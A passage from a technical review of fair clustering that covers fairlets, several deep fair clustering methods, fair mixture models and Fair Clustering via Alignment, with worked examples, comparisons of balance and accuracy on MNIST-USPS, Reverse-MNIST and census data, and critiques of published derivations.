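Until recently, nobody had precisely quantified the bias that batching introduces in either the cost or the coupling, according to *Expected Batch Optimal Transport Plans and Consequences for Flow Matching* (2026), from May. In October, *Scaling Online Optimal Transport Minibatches for Flow Matching* (2026) proved that optimal pairing over the full distributions gives less noisy gradients than random pairing, and described how larger batches recover this advantage. Both papers study flow matching, which has no protected groups or balance requirement, but the advice to match in large batches should apply to fairlets too.

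The batch used for matching can be larger than the batches used for training. A program can encode 4,096 images without storing the activations needed for gradients, build fairlets from them, and then train on 16 smaller batches made up of whole fairlets. Each small batch then automatically has an acceptable mix of groups. The fairlets are slightly out of date by the last of the 16 steps, but $M/m$ should still be close to 1.

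### What happens when partners change

Each refresh can give a point a new partner, and with it a new training target. Many of these changes are probably harmless, because a new partner matters only if it belongs in a different cluster from the old one. In Reverse-MNIST, an original image of a 3 has about 6,000 possible partners that also show a 3, many at nearly the same distance. A tiny change in the features can therefore change the image's partner without changing the cluster the pair should join.

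It may be a bigger problem if wrong partners never change. A loss that pulls partners together lowers the cost of the current fairlets, so the next refresh is more likely to choose them again. Suppose the encoder in the four-point example also multiplies the second coordinate by $h$, so that the two matchings cost $2h$ and $8w$. At $w=h=1$ the first matching has the lower cost, and training to reduce the fairlet cost lowers it further by shrinking $h$ while leaving $w$ unchanged. The trained features in that example required $w=0.1$ and $h=4$, so training on the fairlet cost alone moves $h$ in the wrong direction, and no number of refreshes would correct it. The clustering loss has to change the features enough that better partners have the lower cost, which is a reason to begin with clustering and add fairlets later.

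Deep clustering methods, including DEC, commonly use targets that change as the network trains. The closest method to recomputing fairlets is Zhang and Davidson's, which solves a linear program after every epoch (a pass through the training data) to find balanced cluster labels near the network's current output. The network then trains on these labels, called pseudo-labels because the algorithm produces them itself. Zhang and Davidson introduce them only after the network has learned to cluster without regard to fairness.

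The training loss and the balance both levelled off after about 50 epochs, even though the pseudo-labels kept changing. On MNIST-USPS, accuracy rose from 77.9% for the first set of balanced labels to 93.6% for the final clustering while the pseudo-labels were being refreshed. Zhang and Davidson keep the clustering loss throughout because, they warn, training on the pseudo-labels alone would distort the features and harm the clustering. When they gave the pseudo-labels more weight, balance improved, but accuracy first rose and then fell. They advise using the smallest weight that gives acceptable balance.

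Refreshed fairlets may be less stable than these pseudo-labels. The linear program changes the network's current assignments as little as possible, whereas ordinary fairlets depend only on distances and can link two points that the network assigns to different clusters with high confidence. Penalizing matches between points with different labels would make such links rarer, but it would also make the fairlets more likely to preserve the network's early mistakes.

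## How do deep clustering methods reach balance without fairlets?

Most deep fair clustering methods add a fairness term to the training loss. They can do this because the network gives each input $i$ a probability $y_{ij}$ for every cluster $j$. Summing $y_{ij}$ over the members of a protected group gives a soft count of that group's members in cluster $j$. Soft counts change smoothly with the network's weights $\theta$, so training can move them towards the required mix without pairing any points.

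A loss term of this kind encourages balance but does not guarantee it. The rest of the loss may outweigh it, and balanced soft counts can still produce unbalanced labels. Suppose there are equally many red and blue points, and every red point has probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 for two clusters, while every blue point has 0.49 and 0.51. Both clusters have a balance of 0.96 when measured by soft counts. But each point is assigned to its more probable cluster, so one cluster is entirely red and the other entirely blue. The losses of DEC and IMSAT make this mismatch less likely, because they train the network towards confident assignments.

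### Equal distances from the group means

The earliest method, by Wang and Davidson, adds a geometric condition to DEC. It averages the feature vectors of each protected group to get a group mean $\pi_t$, which they call a fairoid, and tries to place every cluster centre $\mu_k$ at the same distance from all the group means. As in DEC, a formula turns distances into shares:

$$\phi_{kt}=\frac{(1+\lVert \mu_k-\pi_t\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{t'}(1+\lVert \mu_k-\pi_{t'}\rVert^2)^{-1}},\qquad \ell_{\text{fair}}=\sum_k\sum_t \psi_{kt}\log\frac{\psi_{kt}}{\phi_{kt}}.$$

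DEC squares its soft assignments to get sharper targets. The fairness target $\psi_{kt}$ instead uses the thousandth root of a centre's share for each group, which makes the targets nearly equal. If a centre is at distance 1 from one group mean and 2 from the other, its shares are 0.71 and 0.29. With targets of 0.5 each, the centre adds about 0.10 to the loss.

Equal distances to the group means do not guarantee balance, or the reverse. If red points are at −1 and 1 on a line and blue points are at −10 and 10, both group means are 0, so any centre is equally far from both and the fairness loss is zero. But the three natural clusters, {−10}, {−1, 1} and {10}, each contain only one colour. If red points are instead at 0 and 10 and blue points are at 1 and 11, the clusters {0, 1} and {10, 11} have balance 1. But the group means are 5 and 6, so the centre at 0.5 is 4.5 from one and 5.5 from the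 other, and the loss is positive.

The gains were modest. On records from the 1994 census, with sex as the protected attribute, balance rose from 0.363 with DEC to 0.430, and accuracy fell from 74.4% to 73.5%.

### An adversary that predicts the group

*Deep Fair Clustering for Visual Learning* (Li, Zhao and Liu, 2020) trains a second network, the adversary, to predict an input's protected group from its soft assignment. The loss $L_f$ is the adversary's cross-entropy, the average of $-\log$ of the probability it gives to the correct group. Training adjusts the adversary to lower $L_f$ and the encoder and cluster centres to raise it.

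For a perfect adversary, $L_f$ would equal $H(G)-I(G;P)$, where $H(G)$ is the entropy of the group labels and $I(G;P)$ is the mutual information between group and soft assignment, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Because $H(G)$ is fixed, raising $L_f$ would lower the mutual information. When the mutual information is zero, soft assignments have the same distribution in every group, so every cluster has the same group mix as the dataset and balance is at its maximum. A real adversary is an ordinary network that is still learning and can miss differences between the groups, so training encourages balance but does not guarantee it.

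An encoder could also defeat the adversary by giving every image the same features. To prevent this, Li and colleagues first cluster each group separately and then penalize departures from the result:

$$L_s=\sum_g \big\lVert \hat P_g\hat P_g^\top-P_gP_g^\top\big\rVert^2.$$

The rows of $P_g$ are the current soft assignments of group $g$, and the rows of $\hat P_g$ are those from the separate clustering. Each entry of $P_gP_g^\top$ is the probability that two images share a cluster, which also appears in the must-link loss. A third term sharpens the assignments as DEC does, but within each group, so that one group cannot dominate a cluster.

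None of these terms directly determines which cluster of one group belongs with which cluster of the other. In Reverse-MNIST, suppose the originals and the inverted copies each form ten clean clusters of equal size, one per digit. There are $10!$, or about 3.6 million, ways to pair each original cluster with an inverted one. All have balance 1 and the same value of $L_s$, including those that pair the original 3s with the inverted 8s. Only the similarities that the encoder happens to learn favour the correct pairing. Li and colleagues estimated the accuracy of the best and worst ways of joining separately clustered groups. Their method came close to the best on MNIST-USPS, on faces with and without glasses, and on pictures of office objects. They do not list Reverse-MNIST among these successes, and the method's accuracy there was 57.7%.

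The adversary receives only the soft assignments, so the features themselves may still reveal the group. On 2,000 faces, half of them with glasses, the two clusters were almost perfectly balanced, with a balance of 0.986. But a new classifier trained on the features predicted who wore glasses with 91.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Adversarial Fair Multi-View Clustering* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the adversary to the features instead. Each item in the data has several views, or separate descriptions, such as the images and sound of a film clip. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary passes features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. One training pass can then improve the adversary and make the features harder for it to use.

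Removing every trace of the protected group is a stricter requirement than balance. If the group is correlated with the differences that separate the clusters, removing it also removes information that the clustering needs. Like the earlier adversary, this approach does not enforce the required ratio on the final labels.

### Mutual information between group and cluster

With a handful of groups and clusters, an adversary is unnecessary, because the mutual information follows directly from a small table of soft counts. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Fair Clustering via Maximizing and Minimizing Mutual Information*, use it as the fairness loss. Let $p_{tk}$ be the fraction of all inputs that belong to group $t$ and cluster $k$, and let $p_t$ and $p_k$ be the overall fractions for the group and the cluster. Then

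$$I(G;C)=\sum_{t,k}p_{tk}\log\frac{p_{tk}}{p_t\,p_k}.$$

This is zero exactly when every cluster has the dataset's mix of groups. The total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{rec}}+\alpha\big[H(C|X)-H(C)\big]+\beta\, I(G;C),$$

where $L_{\text{rec}}$ measures how badly a decoder reconstructs the inputs. The term in brackets is IMSAT's clustering reward with its sign reversed. It prevents the trivial solution of putting everything in one cluster, which would also make $I(G;C)$ zero.

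The penalty $I(G;C)$ becomes very weak close to balance. If one cluster has 30 red and 20 blue points and the other has the reverse, the balance is 0.67 and $I(G;C)$ is 0.020. With splits of 26 and 24, the balance is 0.92 and $I(G;C)$ is only 0.0008, so the penalty does little to close the remaining gap.

Mutual information also weights clusters by size, while balance depends on the worst cluster. For example, a dataset of 500 red and 500 blue points could be split into one cluster of ten red points and a second cluster of all the others. Balance is then 0, but $I(G;C)$ is about 0.007, roughly a third of its value for the clustering with balance 0.67. A small single-group cluster can therefore survive training with almost no penalty.

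Mini-batches add another difficulty because, even if assignments are independent of the group, assignments in a random batch will differ between groups by chance. With two groups, ten clusters and 256 inputs, these differences produce an estimated mutual information of about 0.018 on average, so part of the training signal would only correct sampling noise.

Zeng and colleagues give each group its own decoder. For example, the decoder for inverted digits can supply the white background, so the encoder is less likely to keep that information in the features. When the researchers swapped the decoders on MNIST-USPS, digits from one collection came out in the style of the other.

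These decoders may contribute more to balance than the fairness loss does. On MNIST-USPS, where the maximum balance is about 0.12, the full method reached 0.107. Without the $I(G;C)$ term it still reached 0.082, whereas k-means on standard autoencoder features had a balance of 0. Removing the clustering term had a similar effect on balance, which fell to 0.090, and reduced accuracy from 96.7% to 89.6%.

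### Balanced labels from an integer program

Zhang and Davidson use a network of the IMSAT kind and train it on balanced pseudo-labels, which they compute with an integer program. Let $\hat y_{ij}$ be 1 if input $i$ gets label $j$ and 0 otherwise, let $G_t$ be the inputs in group $t$, and let $\rho_t$ be that group's share of the dataset. The integer program is

$$\min_{\hat y}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1-\sum_{j=1}^{K}y_{ij}\hat y_{ij}\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\hat y_{ij}=1,\qquad \sum_{i\in G_t}\hat y_{ij}=\rho_t\,|C_j|.$$

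The objective is low when the network already assigns high probability to each input's label. The first condition requires every input to have exactly one label, and the second requires each cluster to have the same mix of groups as the dataset.

The program has $N\cdot K$ variables, one for each combination of an input and a cluster. For MNIST-USPS with ten clusters, that is 672,910 variables, compared with 437 million possible pairs between the two collections. For Reverse-MNIST, the figures are 1.2 million and 3.6 billion. The program uses only the network's current output, so it needs no distances between inputs.

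The size $|C_j|$ is the number of inputs for which cluster $j$ is currently the most probable. With the sizes fixed, the required counts $\rho_t|C_j|$ are constants, and each condition involves only one group. The program therefore splits into a separate transportation problem for each group, in which every input supplies one unit and every cluster receives a fixed number.

For example, suppose a network assigns four red and four blue points to two clusters. Its probabilities for the first cluster are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 for the red points and 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the blue ones. Giving each point its more probable label puts three red points and one blue in the first cluster, and one red and three blue in the second, so balance is 1/3. Each cluster has four points, so a balance of 1 requires two of each colour. The correction that increases the objective least moves the red point with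 probability 0.7 to the second cluster and the blue point with 0.3 to the first. Each move adds 0.4, raising the objective from 2.0 to 2.8.

### Are the required counts whole numbers?

Zhang and Davidson solve the problem with ordinary linear programming, which is fast but can return fractions. They argue that this cannot happen here because the constraint matrix is totally unimodular, meaning that every square submatrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1. Their proof describes a smaller matrix than the full system, but the full matrix is also totally unimodular because each variable appears once in the condition for its input and once in the condition for its cluster and group, the standard pattern of a transportation problem.

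However, total unimodularity guarantees whole-number solutions only when the right-hand sides are also whole numbers, and $\rho_t|C_j|$ usually isn't. In MNIST-USPS, 7,291 of the 67,291 images come from USPS, so a cluster of 6,729 images should contain 729.09 of them. Because 7,291 and 67,291 have no common factor, the required count is a whole number only if a cluster contains the entire dataset or nothing. With ten non-empty clusters, the program as printed therefore has no whole-number solution, and linear programming must split some images between clusters. On Reverse-MNIST, where each group's share is one half, a whole-number solution exists only if every cluster has an even number of images.

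Zhang and Davidson describe rounding the assignments to get the cluster sizes, but not how they round the group counts. They must have rounded them somehow, because they report valid labels with a balance of 0.120.

A sound procedure is to round each required count up or down so that the counts still add up to the right group and cluster sizes. Such a rounding always exists, because finding it is another transportation problem with whole-number limits. Every count is then off by less than one, as in the essentially fair clusterings of Bercea and colleagues. Rounding to 729 or 730 USPS images hardly matters in a cluster of 6,729 images, but in a cluster of five the required count is 0.54, and rounding it down would leave the cluster with a balance of 0.

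### Training on the balanced labels

If $c_i$ is the balanced label of input $i$, the network learns the labels through the cross-entropy loss

$$\ell_{\text{Fair}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log y_{i,c_i}.$$

The published equation lacks the minus sign, so minimizing it as printed would train the network away from the balanced labels. In the eight-point example, the red point that keeps its label has a probability of 0.9 for that label and a loss of 0.11. The red point that changes label has a probability of 0.3 for its new label and a loss of 1.20. Training therefore acts most strongly on the points whose labels must change.

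The combined loss is

$$\ell=\ell_C+\beta\,\ell_{\text{Fair}}+\gamma\,\ell_{\text{Aug}},$$

with $\beta=4$ and $\gamma=1$. The clustering loss $\ell_C$ is $H(Y|X)-H(Y)$ plus a small penalty on large weights. The augmentation loss $\ell_{\text{Aug}}$ corresponds to IMSAT's term $R$, with each input changed slightly in the direction that affects the output most. The full procedure is as follows.

1. Train the network with $\ell_C$ and $\ell_{\text{Aug}}$ until it separates the data into clusters.
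2. Compute the soft assignments of the whole dataset.
3. Solve the program for the nearest balanced labels.
4. Train for one epoch on mini-batches with the combined loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Only step 3 guarantees balance, up to rounding and only for the training data. The network's output in step 5 approaches the labels but may not match them. A user who needs the guarantee can solve the program again after training and use its labels, though these do not cover new inputs.

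In an experiment with looser requirements, Zhang and Davidson allowed each group's share of a cluster to differ from its share of the dataset by up to a set tolerance. USPS images make up 10.8% of MNIST-USPS, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows their share of a cluster to fall to 9.8%. The lowest balance allowed is then $0.098/0.902$, or about 0.109.

| Tolerance | Lowest balance allowed in the labels | Balance of the network | Accuracy |
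|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.122 | 0.119 | 93.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.103 | 90.3% |
| 0.02 | 0.097 | 0.095 | 89.2% |
| 0.03 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 86.9% |
| 0.04 | 0.073 | 0.069 | 84.7% |

In every row the network ended slightly below the lowest balance that its training labels could have. The shortfall is small, but a fixed legal or contractual threshold would require either a margin or the final solve. (With a tolerance, the groups no longer separate into independent problems, because an extra member of one group takes a place from another.)

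### Results from 2019 to 2022

The next table combines the results that Zhang and Davidson published in 2021 with those of Zeng and colleagues.

| Method | MNIST-USPS accuracy | MNIST-USPS balance | Reverse-MNIST accuracy | Reverse-MNIST balance | HAR accuracy | HAR balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMSAT, no fairness | 80.4% | 0 | 52.5% | 0 | 81.2% | 0 |
| Wang and Davidson | 72.5% | 0.039 | 42.5% | 0.430 | 60.7% | 0.166 |
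| Li and colleagues | 82.5% | 0.067 | 57.7% | 0.763 | – | – |
| Zhang and Davidson, first balanced labels | 77.9% | 0.120 | 48.5% | 1.000 | 78.9% | 0.653 |
| Zhang and Davidson, trained network | 93.6% | 0.119 | 58.9% | 0.946 | 86.2% | 0.468 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 96.7% | 0.107 | 88.4% | 0.995 | 88.2% | 0.407 |
| True classes | 100% | 0.120 | 100% | 1.000 | 100% | 0.458 |

In 2021 the integer program gave the best combination of accuracy and balance on all three datasets. A year later the mutual-information method was more accurate on all three, but its balance was lower on MNIST-USPS and HAR. The comparison between papers is approximate. For instance, when Zeng and colleagues reran the adversarial method, they measured 85.7% accuracy on MNIST-USPS and 49.9% on Reverse-MNIST.

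On Reverse-MNIST, Zhang and Davidson's network had a balance of 0.946 but an accuracy of only 58.9%, which again shows that balance alone cannot identify the right clusters. Joining the wrong digits across the two groups would produce this pattern, although other clustering errors could too.

HAR is hard to judge by balance because each of its 30 people counts as a group, so one person missing from one cluster makes the balance 0, as happened with DEC. Zeng and colleagues therefore also divide the entropy of the group mix in the least mixed cluster by that of the whole dataset, which gives a score of at most 1. DEC's clusters were much better mixed than its balance implies, scoring 0.937, compared with 0.993 for Zeng and colleagues' own method.

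Fairness and accuracy rise together on the digit datasets because each digit is about equally common in both groups, which is not true of the classes in every dataset. The true classes therefore already have nearly the maximum balance, so a balance requirement gives the network information about the correct clusters. Zhang and Davidson call this "positive guidance". It would explain why accuracy in the tolerance experiment fell as the requirement got looser.

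Adding the fairness loss can instead reduce accuracy when class proportions differ between groups. On census data, the true classes were incomes above and below $50,000, and the protected attribute was sex. The fairness loss raised balance from 0.401 to 0.489, close to the maximum of 0.492, but reduced accuracy from 64.9% to 62.0%. Ordinary k-means reached 64.7%, so the network offered no real advantage in accuracy on this table of ready-made features.

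### Fair mixture models

Newer work has moved some of these ideas back to models without an encoder. *Fair Model-based Clustering*, from February 2026, fits a mixture model, which treats the data as draws from $K$ probability distributions, usually Gaussians. If distribution $k$ has density $f_k$ and overall weight $\pi_k$, the soft assignment is

$$\psi_k(x)=\frac{\pi_k f_k(x)}{\sum_l \pi_l f_l(x)}.$$

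For two groups $X_1$ and $X_2$, the fairness penalty is the largest gap between their average assignments to any cluster:

$$\Delta=\max_k\left|\frac{1}{|X_1|}\sum_{x\in X_1}\psi_k(x)-\frac{1}{|X_2|}\sum_{x\in X_2}\psi_k(x)\right|.$$

Training maximizes the log-likelihood of the data minus $\lambda\Delta$. The number of parameters does not grow with the dataset, and after training, the formula can assign a new point to a cluster without knowing the point's group. Training can compute the likelihood on mini-batches, but it estimates $\Delta$ from a fixed random sample so that it doesn't have to recalculate the group mix from every batch.

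On the 2.46 million records of the 1990 census, with batches and a sample of 10% each, training took 253 seconds on average, compared with 2,218 for SFC. The gap was 0.002, and balance was 0.896 against a maximum of about 0.94. Balance can be noticeably lower even when the gap is tiny, because the gap is an absolute difference. If a small cluster contains 4% of the men and 3.8% of the women, the gap is 0.002 but balance is 0.89. Training on 1% of the records and then assigning the rest gave a balance of 0.851.

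The method has a proven bound on the error from using a sample, but the bound is loose. One of its two terms is $8\sqrt{2\log(8/\delta)/n'}$, where $n'$ is the size of the smaller group in the sample and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. For this census sample and $\delta=0.05$, that term alone is about 0.07. With ten equal clusters, a gap of 0.07 could mean that a cluster has 14% of one group and 7% of the other. The measured balance is much better than the theory guarantees. The method only encourages fairness through $\lambda$.

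### Penalties for many groups

Several sensitive attributes together create many groups, because ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*, measure unfairness by

$$\Delta=\max_s \pi_s\sum_k\big|p_k-p_{k|s}\big|,$$

where $\pi_s$ is now the share of the data in combination $s$, $p_k$ is the share of all points in cluster $k$, and $p_{k|s}$ is the share of that combination's points in the cluster.

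The absolute values make this penalty awkward to minimize, since changing one assignment affects every share. Lee and colleagues use the fact that $|a|$ is the largest value of $\beta a$ for $\beta$ between −1 and 1. Their algorithm first finds the signs and the combinations with the largest violation. With these fixed, the penalty becomes a sum with one term per point, so gradient steps can update all the soft assignments in parallel. This resembles adversarial training, but a formula gives the solution to the adversarial step, so no second network needs training. The method uses k-means on fixed features, but the same penalty could in principle be applied to a network's soft assignments.

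The weight $\pi_s$ keeps tiny groups from dominating the penalty, but it can also hide large unfairness. Suppose all 1,024 combinations are equally common and one cluster contains all the women while the other contains all the men. The penalty is only about 0.001 because each combination has a small share, but the gap for sex alone is 0.5. Lee and colleagues therefore offer a version that also checks each attribute separately. Neither version guarantees balance, and a very small group can be missing from a cluster with almost no effect on $\Delta$.

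Other recent methods also rely on penalties. *A Deep Latent Factor Graph Clustering with Fairness-Utility Trade-off Perspective* (2025) clusters the nodes of a network, such as people linked by friendships, by factoring its table of links through several layers. A single weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the method penalizes differences between each cluster's soft group shares and those of the whole network. *Multi-View Fair Clustering Guided by Cross-View Sensitive Information Discrepancy* (2026) describes several competing methods for data with multiple views. One matches the group mix in each cluster to the overall mix, another adds a fairness term to spectral clustering, and a third is the adversarial method of Jiang and colleagues.

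Some deep fair clustering does not aim at balance at all. The deep version of UniFair, which Karra and colleagues published in June 2026, minimizes

$$\alpha L_{\text{rec}}+\beta L_{\text{cmp}}+\lambda_{\text{soc}}\max_g L_g-\lambda_{\text{sep}}\min_g S_g.$$

Here $L_{\text{cmp}}$ is the k-means cost of the features, $L_g$ is the average cost for group $g$, and $S_g$ is the average squared distance of the group's points from the nearest boundary between clusters. Minimizing the loss lowers the cost of the worst-off group and moves the group nearest the boundaries away from them. The loss contains no group counts, so it does not encourage balance, and a clustering in which each cluster contains only one group can have a very low loss.

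Karra and colleagues compared UniFair with the adversarial method on MNIST-USPS. The two groups' average costs were 0.59 and 0.26 with the adversarial method, a ratio of more than 2, and 0.07 and 0.06 with UniFair. The absolute values are not comparable between methods because the two encoders use different scales, but the ratios show that a network trained to make clusters independent of the group can still fit one group much less closely than the other.

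## Do fairlets work on features from an already trained network?

Fairlets need fixed distances, and an encoder supplies them once its training has stopped. The simplest way to combine the two is to work in stages:

1. Train an encoder without regard to fairness, or download one that someone else has trained.
2. Freeze its weights and compute a feature vector for every input.
3. Build fairlets from the distances between these vectors, then cluster the fairlets as usual.

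Because $\theta$ no longer changes, both guarantees hold again. Every fairlet stays in one cluster, so the required balance holds exactly. For equally large groups, the k-median cost is at most about 2.74 times the minimum for these particular features. If the encoder gives a 4 and a 9 similar features, a fairlet that joins them has a low cost, and the theorem still holds even though the clustering puts two different digits together.

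New inputs still don't belong to any fairlet. Solving a new fair assignment for each batch would restore balance, but *Fair Model-based Clustering* points out that this doesn't work when inputs arrive one at a time.

### SFC on image features

In 2021, Zhang and Davidson ran SFC on features from a pretrained autoencoder. SFC reached the highest possible balance on both digit datasets, but its accuracy was only 17.6% on MNIST-USPS and 26.8% on Reverse-MNIST. Random assignment to ten clusters would give about 10%.

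Later results differ widely. The table shows accuracy, with balance in brackets. Office-31 contains pictures of 31 kinds of office object, and the protected groups are pictures from Amazon and pictures from a webcam. "Repair" is the method of Bera and colleagues, which keeps the centres of an ordinary clustering and reassigns the points.

| Dataset | Reported by | k-means | SFC | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
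| MNIST-USPS | Zhang and Davidson | – | 17.6% (0.120) | 62.1% (0.093) |
| MNIST-USPS | Zeng and colleagues | 76.3% (0) | 14.2% (0.112) | 58.4% (0.095) |
| Reverse-MNIST | Zhang and Davidson | – | 26.8% (1.000) | 29.5% (0.667) |
| Reverse-MNIST | Zeng and colleagues | 41.0% (0) | 51.3% (1.000) | 26.9% (0.666) |
| Office-31 | Zeng and colleagues | 63.8% (0) | 38.0% (0.267) | 67.1% (0.204) |
| Office-31 | Kim and colleagues | 63.8% (0.192) | 61.6% (0.267) | – |

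Kim and colleagues also give 51.3% for SFC on Reverse-MNIST in their 2025 paper, but this is almost certainly the 2022 figure from the fourth row. They took the better of their own rerun and the published result, and a second quality measure also matches. The rise from 26.8% to 51.3% therefore more likely comes from different autoencoders than from progress between 2021 and 2025. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its inputs, which doesn't require placing an inverted 3 near an ordinary 3. The distances between the two groups, which determine the fairlets, could therefore vary a lot from one autoencoder to another.

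The two Office-31 results have the same balance but differ by almost 24 percentage points in accuracy. Their normalized mutual information (NMI) is nearly the same, at 60.7% in one paper and 61.2% in the other. NMI is 100% when the clusters match the true classes and 0 when the clusters are unrelated to them. The two clusterings therefore contained about the same amount of information about the objects' classes, and accuracy alone exaggerates the difference.

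SFC probably does poorly on digits largely because of its grid. K-means on the autoencoder features had a balance of 0 on both digit datasets, which suggests that the features separate the groups. If so, SFC's first cuts also separate them, producing cells that contain only one group. SFC then removes every point from these cells and matches the removed points arbitrarily, so the resulting fairlets are close to random.

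Random fairlets severely limit accuracy. In a pair with two different digits, at most one image can be in the right cluster. If a share $p$ of the pairs show the same digit, accuracy is at most $(1+p)/2$. Random pairs show the same digit 10% of the time, so the limit for Reverse-MNIST is 55%. In MNIST-USPS, each USPS image must share a fairlet with about eight MNIST images. In a random set of ten digits, the most common digit appears 2.7 times on average, so accuracy can't exceed about 27%. All four SFC results on digits are below these limits.

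The repair method's results support this explanation. Zhang and Davidson ran the method on the same kind of features as SFC, and it reached about 60% accuracy on MNIST-USPS, although at a lower balance. Those features evidently contained far more information about the digits than SFC's clusters did.

### Choosing the pairs and the centres together

Fair Clustering via Alignment (FCA; Kim et al., ICML 2025) replaces the grid with exact matching and updates the matching as the cluster centres move.

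For two equally large groups, the method uses the exact split of the k-means cost mentioned earlier, which is easy to derive for a pair. Let $x$ be a red point, $T(x)$ its blue partner, $\mu$ the centre of their cluster and $m=(x+T(x))/2$ their midpoint. With $h=(x-T(x))/2$, the two points are at $m+h$ and $m-h$, so

$$\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2=\lVert m-\mu\rVert^2+2h\cdot(m-\mu)+\lVert h\rVert^2,$$
$$\lVert T(x)-\mu\rVert^2=\lVert m-\mu\rVert^2-2h\cdot(m-\mu)+\lVert h\rVert^2.$$

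The middle terms cancel when we add the two lines. Since $\lVert h\rVert^2=\lVert x-T(x)\rVert^2/4$, the average cost per point is

$$\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{x\ \text{red}}\Big(\underbrace{\frac{\lVert x-T(x)\rVert^2}{4}}_{\text{matching}}+\underbrace{\Big\lVert \frac{x+T(x)}{2}-\mu_{k(x)}\Big\rVert^2}_{\text{clustering}}\Big),$$

where $n_0$ is the number of red points and $k(x)$ is the cluster of the pair. The clusterings with balance 1 are exactly those that keep such pairs whole, so the matching and centres that minimize this sum give the best fair clustering, and the problem needs no separate balance constraint.

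The fairlet method first minimizes the matching term alone, then fixes $T$ and minimizes the clustering term. This can give a worse total than minimizing both terms together. For example, suppose we want two clusters, with one red and one blue point at $(0,0)$ and another such pair at $(10,0)$. Two more red points lie at $(4,2)$ and $(6,-2)$, and two more blue points at $(6,2)$ and $(4,-2)$. The points at the ends have partners at distance 0, and the four in the middle can form horizontal pairs at distance 2 or vertical pairs at distance 4.

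| Middle pairs | Matching cost | Clustering cost | Total k-means cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 4 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Vertical | 16 | 32 | 48 |

Fairlet decomposition uses the horizontal pairs because they are shorter. Their midpoints, $(5,2)$ and $(5,-2)$, lie halfway between the two ends, so neither pair fits well in either cluster. The vertical pairs have midpoints $(4,0)$ and $(6,0)$, one nearer each end, and produce the same clusters as ordinary k-means. Requiring fairness therefore does not increase the k-means objective here, but using fairlets increases it by 11%. The paper's own example, mentioned earlier, shows the same effect.

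FCA alternates between the two parts of the problem:

1. Choose starting centres.
2. Find the cheapest matching, where the cost of pairing red point $x$ with blue point $y$ is $\lVert x-y\rVert^2/4+\min_k\lVert (x+y)/2-\mu_k\rVert^2$.
3. Run k-means on the midpoints of the pairs to update the centres.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres stop moving.

In the example, ordinary k-means places its centres at $(2,0)$ and $(8,0)$. If FCA starts there, each horizontal pair adds $1+13=14$ to the objective and each vertical pair adds $4+4=8$, so FCA chooses the vertical pairs, which are the better matching, in its first round.

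Neither step can raise the total cost as long as k-means continues from the current centres, but the alternation can stop too early. If FCA starts from the centres of the fairlet solution, $(3.33,0)$ and $(10,0)$, the two matchings have the same cost, so FCA may never switch from one to the other. Still, a run that starts from a fairlet solution can't end with a higher cost than that solution, so it keeps the fairlets' approximation factor. It therefore makes sense to run FCA from both starting points and keep the better result.

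Such a run would also have a firmer guarantee than the paper's. Kim and colleagues state an approximation factor of $\tau+2$ for perfect fairness, where $\tau$ is the factor of the ordinary k-means algorithm that supplies the starting centres. But their proof applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, which don't satisfy it.

### Unequal groups and large datasets

When the groups differ in size, FCA replaces the matching with a fractional coupling. The midpoint becomes the weighted average $\pi_0x_0+\pi_1x_1$, where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the groups' shares of the data, and the matching term becomes $\pi_0\pi_1\lVert x_0-x_1\rVert^2$. The paper prints the coefficient as $2\pi_0\pi_1$, but for equal groups that gives 1/2, twice the 1/4 in the paper's own theorem for that case. Code using the printed coefficient would put too much weight on keeping partners close.

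In its last step, FCA assigns each point to the cluster that holds most of its mass, which lowers balance slightly. Users who want less than the maximum balance can exempt a chosen share of the coupled mass from the fairness requirement, and FCA treats that share as ordinary k-means would. On the Adult data (records from the 1994 US census), this version reached a balance of 0.473. Another method, which maximizes balance while keeping the clustering objective under a set limit, reached 0.443 at about the same k-means objective value.

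Kim and colleagues also measured the time saved by splitting the data into random parts of 1,024 points. Computing the coupling for the full dataset took 32 times as long on Adult and 11 times as long on a sample of 20,000 records from the 1990 census.

With Sinkhorn couplings, balance on Adult fell as the smoothing increased, but the k-means cost did not change steadily. It was 0.328 with exact couplings, 0.330 at $\varepsilon=0.01$, 0.315 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 0.350 at $\varepsilon=1$. Medium smoothing therefore lowered the cost but also reduced balance, while the strongest smoothing made both worse.

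### How much do fairlets lose?

The next table compares k-means costs per point on three tabular datasets, with balance in brackets.

| Dataset | Highest balance | Ordinary k-means | Original fairlets | SFC | FCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.494 | 0.295 (0.223) | 0.507 (0.488) | 0.534 (0.489) | 0.328 (0.493) |
| Bank | 0.649 | 0.208 (0.325) | 0.378 (0.639) | 0.410 (0.632) | 0.264 (0.645) |
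| Census 1990 | 0.969 | 0.403 (0.024) | 1.124 (0.941) | 1.015 (0.937) | 0.477 (0.962) |

FCA and SFC reached nearly the same balance on Adult, but FCA's cost was 11% higher than that of ordinary k-means, while SFC's was 81% higher. FCA also did better when Kim and colleagues switched to the k-median cost, for which SFC was designed. Most of the improvement over SFC came early in the run. On a differently scaled version of Adult, FCA's cost was 1.923 after ten rounds with one k-means step each and 1.875 after the full run, compared with 3.399 for SFC.

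Mantuano and colleagues blame such losses on compression, because replacing the data with fairlets discards information. SFC's approximations don't seem to be the main cause, since the original fairlets' cost was only 5% to 8% lower than SFC's on Adult and Bank, and was higher on the census data. The group sizes probably matter more. Fairlets made of whole points often have to be large to get close to the maximum balance, while a fractional coupling can match unequal groups without forming large sets.

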